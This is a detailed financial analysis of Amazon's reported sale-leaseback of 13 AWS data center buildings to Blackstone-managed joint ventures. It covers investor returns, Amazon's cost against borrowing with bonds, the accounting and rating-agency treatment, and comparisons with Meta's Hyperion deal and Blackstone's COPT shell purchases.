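A first-year return is not worth much if the buildings lose their value by 2038. To see how much that matters, imagine that the joint ventures have no debt, collect 12 years of rent and then sell. The yearly return is the rate *r* at which those payments, discounted back to the purchase date, are together worth $5.0 billion:

$5.0 billion = sum of [$350 million × 1.0275ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ] for years 1 to 12 + residual value ÷ (1 + *r*)¹²

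The calculation assumes that every lease lasts exactly 12 years and that Amazon pays its rent at the end of each year. The last column below adds the mortgages. It assumes that the joint ventures pay 5.5% interest for all 12 years, repay no principal until the sale and pass all the remaining rent to the owners.

| Residual value | Yearly return before debt | Yearly return with mortgages |
|---|---|---|
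| Nothing | −0.3% | 3.9% |
| $2.5 billion | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| $5.0 billion | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| $6.9 billion | 9.75% | 13.2% |

All of these returns are before the trust's fees. The $6.9 billion in the last row is what the buildings would sell for if Amazon renewed, the rent increases continued and the next year's rent, $485 million, was again 7% of the price.

With mortgages, the first two rows are the same because the owners get nothing from the sale in either case. If the buildings are worthless, the lenders lose $2.5 billion and the owners keep the rent they have already received. In practice, lenders would probably start withholding rent well before the buildings became worthless, so 3.9% overstates the owners' return.

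The 7.0% interest rate at which borrowing stops helping applies only to the first year. Over 12 years, loans at 5.5% raise the owners' return if the buildings sell for more than about $2.9 billion, and loans at 7.0% raise it if they sell for more than about $4.1 billion. The owners' decision about how much to borrow therefore depends partly on what they expect the buildings to be worth in 2038.

A sale at $5.0 billion allows for some decline in value, since after 12 years of 2% inflation that sum would buy what $3.9 billion buys today. If buyers still wanted annual income of only 7% of the price, the buildings would need to earn $350 million, 28% less than Amazon's rent would be by then. But buyers usually want a higher rate for an older building. At 9%, the buildings would need to earn $450 million, only 7% less than the rent.

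### What could raise or lower that value

The main argument that the buildings will hold their value is that electricity is scarce. 金融界 points out that new high-voltage lines in the US take 10 years on average and that substations can wait years for a connection. It concludes that these shells will not lack tenants as long as the grid is short of capacity. Pell made a similar argument in August, also citing labor shortages and growing local opposition to new data centers, and put vacancy in the trust's target markets at 0.4%.

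This argument is strong for the next several years, but Amazon's leases last longer. A 10-year transmission project that starts now would finish in 2036, two years before the average lease ends. Pell also expects the industry to double in size over the next several years, and each finished data center is another place Amazon could move to. The 0.4% figure is weak evidence about the four Mississippi buildings, which are outside those markets.

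Local opposition may be the more durable protection, because a county that refuses new data centers makes the existing ones more valuable. But that opposition could also lead to higher taxes or restrictions on the buildings already there.

Building designs could change a great deal in 12 years. Newer AI computers are heavier and use more power per rack than older ones, and many need liquid cooling. A building can be hard to reuse if its floors can't carry the weight or it has no room for the pipes. Shells have an advantage because most of the equipment that goes out of date belongs to Amazon. When an analyst asked in August whether the trust preferred buildings for training AI models or for running them, Pell said it was "pretty agnostic", since demand for computing would grow either way. That seems right about land and power, but less obviously so about a particular building, or about a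 remote site if future tenants want computers close to their users.

金融界's main worry is Amazon's bargaining power after year 12. If demand for AI has disappointed by then, 金融界 expects buyers to want one discount because the buildings have only ever had one tenant and another because they are so specialized. It cites SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, which cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion. Spending would still be very large at the lower figure. In August the trust expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 on all kinds of investment, and about $3 trillion over five years.

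Amazon's renewal options also limit the resale price. At a market rent of $600 million, a buyer who wanted a 7% yield would pay $8.6 billion if the buildings could be rented to anyone, but only about $6.9 billion if Amazon could renew at $485 million. Unless the leases reset the rent to the market level at renewal, $6.9 billion is closer to the top of the likely price range than to the middle. If Amazon were equally likely to renew, with the buildings worth $6.9 billion, or to leave, with them worth $2.5 billion, the average value would be $4.7 billion. A sale at that price would produce a return of about 7.7% a year before debt.

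Past valuations give some support to both sides. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Record $3.46B Blackstone Deal* reports that the value of a group of QTS data centers rose 18% to $5.62 billion, apparently since their previous refinancing in 2021. Some properties in New Jersey and Texas more than doubled in value, while values fell in areas with too many data centers. CoStar News' *Blackstone's QTS breaks its own record for largest CMBS data center refinancing* (2025) also reports that not every building in the group gained value. The 18% rise is surprisingly small, given that US market rents more than doubled over roughly the same years, by the trust's figures. Long leases may partly explain the gap, because an owner cannot charge the new market rent until the old lease ends.

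The Indiana campus matters most for the trust. If all 13 buildings have the same value and Amazon renews only in Indiana, the nine buildings there would be worth $4.8 billion, assuming the next year's rent is 7% of their value. Even if the Mississippi buildings were then worth nothing, the joint ventures would have earned about 7.8% a year before debt. If Amazon left Indiana and stayed in Mississippi, the four buildings there would be worth $2.1 billion, less than the two campuses' combined mortgages.

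## What Amazon gains and what it gives up

Amazon should receive up to $4.4 billion when the sale closes, enough to cover about a week of its 2026 capital spending. In exchange, it will pay rising rent for 12 years and give up three quarters of whatever the buildings are worth afterward. Amazon could probably raise the same sum more cheaply by selling bonds, so a need for cash doesn't explain the sale well.

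### How much the money matters to Amazon

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, still expects the company to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most of the money goes to AI data centers, but it also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites.

Amazon's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its purchases of property and equipment. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the 12 months to September 30, 2026. Free cash flow, which is what remains after those purchases, was negative $42.4 billion, compared with positive $14.8 billion a year earlier.

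Amazon has borrowed heavily. S&P Global (2025) put Amazon's 2025 debt issuance at $15 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt and spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). ServerNews lists a single Amazon bond issue of $25 billion to pay for AI infrastructure.

| | Amount | $4.4 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending expected in 2026 | $220 billion | 2% |
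| Operating cash flow, 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | 3% |
| Free cash outflow, same 12 months | $42.4 billion | 10% |
| Long-term debt raised, January to March 2026 | $53.4 billion | 8% |

On the October earnings call, Jassy told investors that Amazon could fund its plans (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Amazon also expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Those remarks came two weeks before the contract with the trust and concerned the whole investment program, so they don't explain this deal.

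The explanations in the press are outsiders' interpretations. Rojas sees the deal as a sign that cloud companies are turning to outside capital to build AI infrastructure. According to ServerNews, the research firm Omdia told The Register that a sale-leaseback can make better economic sense than ownership. Omdia added that the hyperscalers' spending is straining their finances and pushing them into the debt markets, probably on a much larger scale than in the past.

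Omdia's point about debt fits the deal, since more than half of Amazon's cash will come from the joint ventures' mortgages. Its point about strain needs some qualification, because Amazon was able to borrow $53.4 billion in three months and is not short of lenders. Shareholders may be less patient. D'Innocenzio reports that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading following the October results, as investors worried about how much cash Amazon was using.

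### What the money costs

In the first year Amazon pays about $350 million of rent and, as co-owner, gets back 24.9% of what the joint ventures have left after interest. With the mortgage rate assumed earlier, 5.5%, that works out as:

$350 million − 24.9% × ($350 million − $137.5 million) = $297 million

$297 million ÷ $4.38 billion = 6.8%

If Amazon could instead sell 12-year bonds at 5%, interest on $4.38 billion of bonds would be $219 million a year, or $78 million less than the deal costs. The 5% rate is an assumption, but Amazon's AA rating should let it borrow for less than the joint ventures pay on non-recourse mortgages. By year 12, Amazon's net payment under the deal would have risen to $388 million, while the bond interest would still be $219 million.

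The bonds and the deal differ even more at the end. With bonds, Amazon would have to repay the debt but would still own all the buildings. Under the deal, it repays nothing directly and receives 24.9% of the buildings' value after the mortgages. If the buildings are worth $5.0 billion, Amazon's share would be $0.62 billion, so it would have given up $4.38 billion of value.

Combining the annual payments and the final loss gives a yearly cost that can be compared with a bond yield. The table shows the case where Amazon leaves after exactly 12 years, the joint ventures repay no principal until then, and Amazon's other costs of running the buildings are the same either way. The last column discounts everything at 5%.

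| Residual value | Yearly cost of the deal to Amazon | Compared with 5% bonds, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0% | $1.4 billion cheaper |
| $2.5 billion | 5.0% | About the same |
| $5.0 billion | 7.6% | $1.0 billion dearer |
| $6.9 billion | 9.2% | $1.8 billion dearer |

The deal therefore costs Amazon less than issuing 5% bonds only if the buildings lose more than about half their value by 2038. If they hold their value, the deal costs Amazon 7.6% a year, compared with 5% for the bonds.

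This comparison makes the deal look a bit worse than it is. With bonds, Amazon keeps the risk that the buildings will be worth little, and most of the extra cost is what the trust charges for taking on that risk. A 5% discount rate suits a promise from Amazon, but the price of a Mississippi data center in 2038 is much less certain. Discounting the residual value at a higher rate would shrink the gap in the last column.

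### Why Amazon might pay more

The most obvious thing Amazon gets for the money is the flexibility to renew the leases or leave. An owner can also leave by selling, but only at whatever price buyers offer at that point. The right to leave has some value to Amazon because its needs in 2038 depend on how AI develops.

It is less clear how much this protection against a fall in the buildings' value is worth to Amazon in particular. Their gross value equals 2.3% of one year of Amazon's capital spending. If demand for data centers collapsed, the loss Amazon avoided on these 13 buildings would be small compared with its losses on everything else it had built, including the equipment inside them. Amazon also keeps 24.9% of the joint ventures, so it still bears about a quarter of any fall in the buildings' value until they are worth no more than the mortgages on them.

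Insurance of this kind makes more sense if Amazon can choose what to insure. Amazon knows better than the trust which campuses it expects to need in 12 years, and it could sell the ones it is least sure about. There is no evidence that it did so here, but a buyer has reason to worry about it, which may be part of why the trust wanted a 7.0% capitalization rate.

Another possible reason for the deal is that Amazon wants to sell fewer bonds. Investors limit how much they lend to any one company, so each extra bond issue could push up the yield on the next. But if Amazon would otherwise sell $50 billion of bonds a year, avoiding $4.4 billion of them would have to lower the yield on the rest by about 0.17 percentage points to recover the $78 million. That seems like a large drop for a 9% cut in issuance.

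The argument for the deal is stronger if Amazon is using it as a trial. Amazon expects to spend more in 2027, and a working arrangement with property investors could be useful if bond investors later became reluctant to lend. Paying an extra $78 million in the first year to set up that arrangement would be easy to justify, since Amazon's operating income in the third quarter was $28.1 billion, or about $300 million a day. This motive is a guess, and a single transaction can't confirm it.

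Tax could narrow the cost difference somewhat. Amazon can deduct all of its rent, including the part for land, while an owner can't depreciate land. As a REIT, the trust can also accept a lower rent than an ordinary taxed landlord. But Amazon may owe tax on a gain at closing if the joint ventures are paying more for the buildings than they cost to construct.

The deal could also improve Amazon's free cash flow, which could matter a good deal given how shareholders reacted in October. Amazon calculates free cash flow as operating cash flow minus purchases of property and equipment, net of incentives and proceeds from property sales. If the transfer to the joint ventures counts as a sale, most or all of the $4.4 billion should therefore improve free cash flow, whereas the proceeds of a bond issue would not. On the latest 12-month figures, the outflow would fall from $42.4 billion to about $38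 billion.

Amazon rarely raises this much from property at once. Its property sales and incentives brought in a total of $3.7 billion in the 12 months to March 2026, according to its first-quarter filing. The deal would improve free cash flow for only one year, and the rent would reduce it in every year after that.

### Whether the buildings leave the balance sheet

The deal probably removes the data center shells from Amazon's balance sheet, but not most of what Amazon owes. Amazon's own equipment inside the shells stays on its books either way. 金融界's report therefore probably overstates the change when its headline describes the data centers as leaving the balance sheet and the article credits the deal with restructuring it.

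Under US accounting rules, a sale-leaseback counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the property. The usual signs of control are that the buyer holds legal title, owes the seller payment and takes on most of the risks and rewards of ownership. Leasing the property back to the seller does not by itself prevent the buyer from gaining control.

A right to buy the property back would usually keep it on Amazon's books, because the joint venture would not really control a building that Amazon could reclaim whenever it chose. The rules make an exception when the option price is the market value at the time of exercise and very similar assets are readily available elsewhere. But accountants generally treat every piece of real estate as unique, so a building can hardly ever meet the second condition. Even an option at full market price would therefore normally keep the Indiana campus on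 Amazon's books. A right of first refusal is less of a problem, because Amazon could use it only after the owners had decided to sell.

If the transfer does not qualify as a sale, the seller keeps the buildings in its accounts and records the cash as a liability, much like a loan. Amazon already accounts for some data centers and warehouses this way. The note *Commitments and Contingencies* in its accounts lists $9.6 billion of payments, including interest, under these financing obligations at the end of 2025. Their implied interest rate is 2.9%.

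#### The test on the lease

The leaseback can also undo the sale. US rules divide leases into operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting, and finance leases, which resemble buying on credit. If Amazon's lease is a finance lease, the transfer does not count as a sale. Meeting any one of five conditions makes it a finance lease:

| Condition | AWS buildings |
|---|---|
| The tenant owns the building at the end | No, Amazon returns it |
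| The tenant has an option to buy and is reasonably certain to use it | Unlikely, since such an option would probably defeat the sale anyway |
| The lease covers most of the building's remaining life, often taken as 75% | About 30%, if a new shell lasts 40 years |
| The present value of the rent is nearly all of the building's value, often taken as 90% | About 71% |
| The building is so specialized that only this tenant could use it | Unlikely, since another hyperscaler could fit out the shells |

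The present value is what the future rent is worth today. With payments at the end of each year and a discount rate of 5%, it is:

$350 million × [1 − (1.0275 ÷ 1.05)¹²] ÷ (0.05 − 0.0275) = about $3.6 billion

The more exact figure of $3.56 billion is 71% of the $5.0 billion gross value. The discount rate would have to fall to about 1.3% for the present value of the rent to reach the 90% threshold. A single 14-year lease on the same terms would come to 81%. Neither result is close enough to the threshold to make the classification doubtful.

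The renewal options are a more serious complication. Amazon must count a renewal as part of the lease if it is reasonably certain to use it. If it counted the first 10 years of renewal at the same rising rent, the present value of the lease payments would be about $5.9 billion, more than the buildings are worth, and the transfer would no longer qualify as a sale. Amazon can probably leave the renewals out, because reasonable certainty is hard to establish for a choice 12 years away and much of the equipment it installs now will be old by then. Leaving them out would be harder to justify if the renewal rent were far below the market.

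Part of the price could also count as a loan. If the market rent were only $320 million, buyers who wanted a 7% return would pay about $4.6 billion. The accountants would then have to treat the remaining $0.4 billion of the price as a loan to Amazon, though the rest could still count as a sale.

#### What remains after a sale

Amazon would then have to decide whether to include the joint ventures in its own accounts. A company generally does this when it controls the decisions that most affect a venture's results and has a large share of its gains or losses. The trust will manage these ventures and own 75.1% of them, so the trust should include them in its accounts instead. Amazon would report its stake as a single investment of about $0.6 billion, and the mortgages would not appear among its debts. This could change if Amazon had strong veto rights or promised to cover falls in the buildings'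 value.

The lease still creates a liability. Since 2019, large US companies have had to record the present value of the rent they owe on almost every lease longer than a year, along with a matching asset, the right to use the property. Amazon must do this for the full rent, although it owns part of the landlord. The table shows the effect on its balance sheet, assuming the buildings stand in its accounts at $5.0 billion and ignoring transaction costs and tax:

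| | Before | After the deal | After selling bonds instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | $5.0 billion | None | $5.0 billion |
| Cash raised | None | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Stake in the joint ventures | None | $0.6 billion | None |
| Right to use the buildings | None | $3.6 billion | None |
| Lease liability | None | $3.6 billion | None |
| Bonds | None | None | $4.4 billion |

Amazon has $3.6 billion more in liabilities and a larger balance sheet than if it owned the buildings outright. Its liabilities are only about $0.8 billion lower than if it had financed the $5.0 billion of buildings with bonds, though the label also differs because companies do not normally report an operating lease liability as debt.

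The deal could even reduce Amazon's operating income. Amazon would record the rent, spread evenly at about $408 million a year, as an operating expense. Under ownership, it would instead record depreciation of about $125 million a year on shells worth $5.0 billion over 40 years, or a little less after excluding the land. Operating income would therefore be about $280 million a year lower than under ownership, which is about one day's operating income for Amazon. Interest on bonds would not reduce operating income because it is deducted after operating income is calculated.

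These sums depend on terms that Amazon and Blackstone have not published, especially any buyback rights. If the deal closes on time, Amazon's accounts for the fourth quarter of 2026, due in early 2027, would be the first to include it. They may not show it separately, because the amounts are small for Amazon. At the end of 2025, Amazon owed $106.9 billion in undiscounted operating lease payments, and the new rent would add less than 5%.

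Most of Amazon's off-balance-sheet obligations are outside this deal. The same note lists $96.4 billion of payments under leases that Amazon had signed but that had not yet begun. A company records a lease liability only when the lease starts, so none of that sum counted as a liability at the end of 2025. The $96.4 billion is about 20 times the rent on the 13 AWS buildings.

### What rating agencies count

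S&P Global says hyperscalers and AI companies use their financing networks to spread debt beyond their own balance sheets. Whether that lets Amazon borrow more depends largely on how rating agencies treat rent. S&P and Moody's generally add a company's lease liabilities, including those from operating leases, to its debt before they compare the debt with its earnings, so how a liability is labeled matters very little.

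With that adjustment, the deal adds about $3.6 billion to Amazon's debt, compared with $4.4 billion for bonds, which leaves Amazon about $0.8 billion more room to borrow. If an agency also counted Amazon's 24.9% share of the mortgages, another $0.6 billion, the total would rise to $4.2 billion and the difference would shrink to about $0.2 billion. Agencies often leave out the non-recourse debt of a venture that a company doesn't control, but they can include it if they expect the company to support the venture.

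Amazon would have some reason to step in because it has equipment in the buildings, but it would have less reason than most owners, since a lender that took over a campus would normally want Amazon to stay and keep paying rent. Omitting the mortgages therefore seems reasonable. But a saving of $0.8 billion is under 2% of what Amazon borrowed in the first quarter, so room to borrow is a weak reason to pay more than a bond would cost.

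### Leasing back the chips

Amazon may be planning a similar deal for the machines inside some of its data centers. KSL's *Amazon seeks to offload $8 billion of Nvidia chips to investors* summarizes an October 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon wanted to strengthen its balance sheet by moving about $8 billion of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell AI chips into a special-purpose company and renting them back.

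The chips are in more than ten data centers across five US states, as IT之家's *消息称亚马逊考虑剥离并回租80亿美元英伟达Grace Blackwell AI芯片* (2026) reports. The special company expects an investment-grade credit rating and would raise money by selling shares and bonds.

ServerNews treated the chip transfer as decided in its November article on the Blackstone deal. In October, however, The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026) reported that Amazon was holding talks to gauge investors' interest, and ServerNews' own *Amazon отдаст инвесторам ИИ-чипы на $8 млрд и тут же арендует их* (2026) described talks about a possible deal.

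Chips lose value far faster than buildings, so the rent must be a larger share of their value. If investors wanted 8% a year and expected nothing from selling the chips after a five-year lease, Amazon would have to pay about $2.0 billion a year on $8 billion of chips. That is 25% of the chips' value, compared with 7% in the first year for the AWS buildings. The chip investors would recover nearly all their money through rent, while the owners of the buildings depend heavily on what the buildings will be worth when the lease ends.

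The same feature makes it harder to move the chips off Amazon's balance sheet. If the chips last six years, a five-year lease covers 83% of their life, above the usual 75% threshold for a finance lease. Discounted at 5%, the rent would have a present value of about $8.7 billion, or 108% of what the chips are worth. The lease would therefore be a finance lease, and the transfer would not count as a sale. Amazon would keep the chips on its balance sheet and record the cash it received as a liability.

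A shorter lease of three years could pass. With an expected resale value of $3.2 billion, the rent would be about $2.1 billion a year, and its present value would be about 72% of the chips' value. But the investors would then need Amazon or someone else to pay that $3.2 billion for three-year-old chips. Newer chips might make the old ones nearly worthless by then, or a shortage might keep the old ones expensive.

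This puts the two reported aims in conflict. Bond investors will more readily give the special company a good rating if Amazon's promised payments cover most of the debt, but the more those payments cover, the more the lease looks like borrowing by Amazon. If Amazon guaranteed the chips' resale value to reassure investors, the guarantee would count toward the 90% test and might also require Amazon to include the special company in its accounts.

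One Grace Blackwell chip is much like another, unlike a campus in Mississippi, so Amazon might be able to keep an option to buy the chips back at market value and still have the deal count as a sale. That would depend on similar chips being readily available when Amazon wanted to use the option. Jassy told investors in October that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

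## How other data center deals divide the risk

Amazon promises the joint ventures 12 years of rent but apparently does not guarantee the buildings' value afterward. Other deals divide those two risks differently. In October 2025, Meta brought in funds managed by Blue Owl as majority owners of Hyperion, a data center campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta signed a much shorter lease than Amazon's but agreed to cover part of any fall in the campus's value. Between 2019 and early 2023, Blackstone funds bought 90% stakes in 22 data center shells from Corporate Office Properties Trust (COPT), a Maryland property company now called COPT Defense Properties.

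| | AWS portfolio | Hyperion | COPT shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | The trust 75.1%, Amazon 24.9% | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Blackstone funds 90%, COPT 10% |
| Builder | Amazon, before the deal | Meta manages construction and both owners pay | COPT, before the deals |
| Tenant | Amazon | Meta | One per building, not named |
| First lease | 12 years on average | 4 years | Not announced |
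| Guarantee | Amazon.com guarantees the rent | Meta makes a capped payment if it leaves and the value is too low | None announced |
| Debt | $2.5 billion of mortgages | Bonds for part of Blue Owl's share | None announced |
| Who loses first if the buildings fall in value | The trust and Amazon, in proportion to their stakes | Meta up to the cap if it leaves in the first 16 years, then both owners | Blackstone's funds and COPT, in proportion to their stakes |

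### Meta's short lease

Meta (2025) put the cost of developing Hyperion at about $27 billion, more than five times the value of the AWS portfolio. That covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. Blue Owl's funds must provide 80% of it, or $21.6 billion, and are borrowing part of that from the investment manager PIMCO and other bond investors. Meta provides the other $5.4 billion.

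To start the venture, Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. If those sums matched the ownership split, $7 billion for 80% would value the venture at $8.75 billion after the payment, and Meta's stake at $1.75 billion. That stake plus the $3 billion payment would put the land and unfinished buildings at $4.75 billion. Meta therefore took out 63% of the value of what it contributed in cash, while Amazon should take out up to 88%. About $4 billion of Blue Owl's cash stayed in the venture, presumably for construction. Amazon is raising money on finished buildings, while Meta mainly got others to pay for construction it still had to do.

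Blue Owl's investors therefore carry a construction risk that the trust avoids. Meta starts renting only when construction is complete, and Bisnow expects work to continue through 2030. If the campus cost 10% more than planned and the owners split the extra cost in proportion to their stakes, Blue Owl's funds would owe about $2.2 billion more, which exceeds the $1.9 billion the trust is putting into the whole AWS portfolio.

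Bisnow gives Hyperion's initial size as 2 gigawatts. If the $27 billion covers all of that, Hyperion costs $13.5 million per megawatt, compared with $7.7 million for the AWS shells. Hyperion's figure includes power and cooling systems, which supports the idea that missing equipment explains much of the AWS portfolio's lower price.

Meta commits to a lease of only four years, with options to extend, while hyperscale leases typically run for at least 10 years, according to Bisnow. The lease alone would give investors only four years of certain rent on a $27 billion campus, so Meta also gave them a residual value guarantee.

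### How Meta's guarantee works

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, which would be the first lease and three extensions if each extension also lasts four years. In outline:

1. Meta ends a lease or chooses not to renew it.
2. Someone, probably an independent appraiser, establishes what the campus is worth at that point.
3. If the contract's conditions are satisfied, Meta pays the joint venture cash, in an amount that depends on that value.
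4. The payment stops at a cap, and the owners bear any loss beyond it.

Meta did not give the cap, the conditions or the formula in its announcement. In the usual version of such a guarantee, the tenant promises that the property will be worth at least a set amount and pays any shortfall. The invented Nimbus building can show the effect. Suppose Nimbus rents its $100 million building for four years, guarantees a value of $80 million with a cap of $50 million, and then leaves:

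| Value when Nimbus leaves | Shortfall below $80 million | Nimbus pays | Owners have in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | None | Nothing | $90 million |
| $60 million | $20 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| $20 million | $60 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Nothing | $80 million | $50 million | $50 million |

In this example, the owners bear the first $20 million of any loss, then lose more only if the shortfall exceeds the cap. Between those two points, the building could lose half its original value without adding to their losses.

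Nimbus's real cost would be lower than the table suggests if it owned 20% of the venture, as Meta does. When it paid $20 million into the venture, $4 million of that would belong to Nimbus as an owner. (The joint venture agreement could change this by giving the whole payment to the other owner or its lenders.)

If the campus loses value while Meta stays, the guarantee pays nothing. Meta owes only rent, and the owners bear the unrealized loss. Anyone who lends to Blue Owl's side for more than four years therefore depends on Meta either renewing its lease or paying enough when it leaves.

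### What Amazon promises instead

Amazon does not seem to give a guarantee of this kind. The only guarantee Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust described in its November filing covers the tenant's payment obligations under the leases. The full contracts might contain more, but a promise to protect the value of $5.0 billion of buildings would be among the most valuable terms in the deal, so the trust would have had strong reason to tell its shareholders about it.

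The timing of a collapse in demand determines whether Amazon's long lease or Meta's short one protects the owners better. Suppose two identical Nimbus buildings each rent for $7 million in the first year, with increases of 2.75%. One has a 12-year lease and no guarantee of value, and the other has the four-year lease and the guarantee from the table. At the end of year four, the value of both falls to $20 million.

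Under the long lease, Nimbus still owes $69 million of rent over the next eight years, worth about $55 million at that point if discounted at 5%. Under the short lease, Nimbus can leave if it pays $50 million. The owners are in a similar position either way, except that they wait for their money under the long lease and have to find a new tenant immediately under the short one.

If the collapse comes at the end of year 12, the guarantee protects the owners much better. Nimbus can leave the first building and owe nothing for its lost value. If it has kept renewing the lease on the second, leaving would still cost it $50 million. After year 16, neither building's owners would have this kind of protection unless Nimbus had signed another lease.

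A guarantee of value also changes the bargaining over a renewal. At the end of the 12-year lease, Nimbus could demand a large rent cut and leave if the owners refused. That threat is weaker in the building with the guarantee, where leaving would cost Nimbus $50 million and four more years at full rent would cost about $40 million. If the guarantee lapsed by the end of those four years, Nimbus might well prefer to stay, even if it had little use for the building. The trust has no similar leverage over Amazon in 2038.

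These comparisons use a hypothetical cap and guaranteed value. If the cap were $10 million, the guarantee would be worth far less than eight more years of rent. The guaranteed value could also decline, as it often does when a contract ties it to the remaining debt. Meta's announced terms show which years its guarantee covers, but they aren't enough to establish that Blue Owl's investors got a safer deal than the trust's shareholders.

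### The shells Blackstone bought from COPT

Blackstone had used much of the AWS structure before. In June 2019 BREIT, Blackstone's unlisted property fund, formed a joint venture with COPT for seven data center shells, each with a single tenant, as GlobeSt (2019) reported. BREIT took 90% and COPT kept 10%. Blackstone funds took stakes of the same size in three more rounds:

| Date | Shells | Value of the whole | Paid to COPT |
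|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 7 | $265 million | $238.5 million |
| November and December 2020 | 8 | $293 million | about $165 million |
| June 2021 | 2 | $119 million | about $107 million |
| December 2022 and January 2023 | 5 | $278 million | about $250 million |

COPT's total for the 2020 round was much less than 90% of $293 million because it wholly owned only two of the eight shells, and another investor held half of the other six. The two wholly owned shells were valued at $90 million. GlobeSt (2020) reported that COPT received about $84 million for a 40% interest in the other six, and that the other investor received the rest of the equity value.

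In the other three rounds, COPT sold 90% of the ownership for almost exactly 90% of the value. Blackstone's funds may well have borrowed to pay for the COPT shells, but there is no sign in the sums COPT received of borrowing against the 10% it kept. Amazon, by contrast, will also get cash borrowed against the stake it keeps.

The announcements do not name the tenants. COPT's chief executive, Stephen Budorick, said in 2019 only that they had high credit. A COPT spokesperson told Bisnow that the five shells in the last round were in Northern Virginia. Amazon is a reasonable guess for some of them, since AWS occupies all ten of the older Northern Virginia data centers that Blackstone borrowed $550 million against, but the announcements do not connect the two groups of buildings.

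COPT was the landlord, whoever the tenants were, so it gained from high rent both before it sold and afterward as a 10% owner. Amazon will be a part owner that gains when the rent falls. The minority owner's approval rights therefore matter more in the AWS ventures than in the COPT ones, where the two owners mostly wanted the same thing from the tenant.

COPT also put the 2021 proceeds into 1.7 million square feet of buildings under development, 87% of which tenants had already rented as of May that year. After the last round, it did not expect to need any more equity capital in 2023, according to GlobeSt (2023). Developers commonly sell a finished building to a fund that wants steady rent, then use the money to pay for the next one. The trust had mainly described this kind of trade to investors before Amazon became involved.

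The earlier prices are harder to reconcile with the new one. The 22 shells were worth $955 million together, an average of $43 million each, compared with $385 million for an AWS building. Shells in the last round averaged $56 million for about 220,000 square feet, or roughly $253 per square foot. An AWS building of that size would cost $1,750 per square foot.

Rising construction costs can't plausibly explain a sevenfold difference in under four years. The AWS buildings may be much larger than the COPT shells, and they probably come with far more electrical infrastructure. Amazon may also have agreed to an above-market rent. The floor area of the AWS buildings and a list of the electrical equipment sold with them would make the cause much clearer.

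### Does buying from hyperscalers double the market?

The trust is enthusiastic about the deal partly because it sees Amazon as the first of many such sellers. It told investors in November that sale-leasebacks with hyperscalers double its "addressable market", according to secwatch.observer. That term covers everything a company could in principle buy, including assets whose owners may not want to sell.

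In August Pell expected that market to pass $1 trillion over the next several years. Zander (2026) reported in *Blackstone scales data center platform* that Blackstone had given the same figure on its July earnings call, but had said only that it would happen "eventually". Doubling the market would mean roughly another $1 trillion of buildings that hyperscalers own or are going to build.

The summary by secwatch.observer gives the claim without a calculation, but the trust's other figures allow a rough one. It expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest about $3 trillion over five years. If tenants spend two to three times as much on equipment as a building costs, as CoStar News reported, buildings are a quarter to a third of the total:

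$3 trillion × 25% to 33% = $750 billion to $1 trillion

The claim would be about right if the hyperscalers owned all the buildings that house their equipment, but they also rent from developers, and the trust's first $1 trillion already includes those rented buildings. If half the equipment goes into rented buildings, the buildings the hyperscalers own would cost only about $430 billion to $600 billion. The $3 trillion also includes spending outside the US and on things other than data centers, such as Amazon's robots and satellites. A 50% increase therefore seems easier to defend than a doubling.

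The AWS portfolio is worth 2.3% of what Amazon expects to invest in 2026. If all five hyperscalers sold buildings at that rate, they would sell about $68 billion worth in five years, or 7% of the extra $1 trillion. That is more than 13 deals of this size, so for the next few years the trust's access to capital is likely to limit its growth well before the number of sellers does.

There is some evidence that other sellers may follow, though none has been named. In August, three months before the Amazon contract, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust suggested that the cost of building AI infrastructure could create opportunities to work with the hyperscalers themselves. After the announcement, Pell said in an interview that the deal "creates a roadmap to do more such deals with hyperscalers or developers", Rojas reports. Pell has an obvious interest in saying so, and the plan already included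 developers.

Meta's deal is better evidence that hyperscalers want outside owners. But the trust could hardly have bought Hyperion, because the campus is unfinished and the trust promotes its strategy as free of development risk. Meta's four-year lease is also far shorter than the 10 to 20 years in the trust's purchase criteria. Amazon's talks about leasing back $8 billion of chips also suggest demand for outside money, but not that buildings will be for sale. A hyperscaler that wants flexibility may prefer an arrangement like Meta's, and the trust would then have to accept short leases or lose the business to other investors.

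Cost is the other obstacle. Amazon could probably have raised this money more cheaply by borrowing, as could any hyperscaler with a similar credit rating. A company with a weaker rating pays more interest on its bonds, so a sale-leaseback would be more attractive. But its promise to pay rent for 12 years would also be worth less to the trust, which should probably pay less for its leases.

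## Blackstone's other investments in AI infrastructure

The trust is a small part of Blackstone's AI investments. The 13 AWS buildings have a gross value of $5.0 billion, while Blackstone valued the data centers across all its funds at $185 billion in July 2026. Those funds also lend money for AI chips, own gas pipelines and hold shares in AI companies.

### How large a backer Blackstone is

The Irish Times wrote in a subheading to its report on the Amazon deal that Blackstone "aims to become one of the largest backers" of AI infrastructure. The company had stated a larger ambition in 2024, when it bought the Australian data center company AirTrunk. Its president, Jonathan Gray, said then that it was seeking to be "the leading digital infrastructure investor in the world", as Quartz reported. On the first-quarter earnings call in April 2026, chief executive Stephen Schwarzman said "we believe"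 the firm had become the largest investor in AI-related infrastructure in the world (Blackstone, 2026). S&P Global (2026) quoted the sentence in May without the "we believe".

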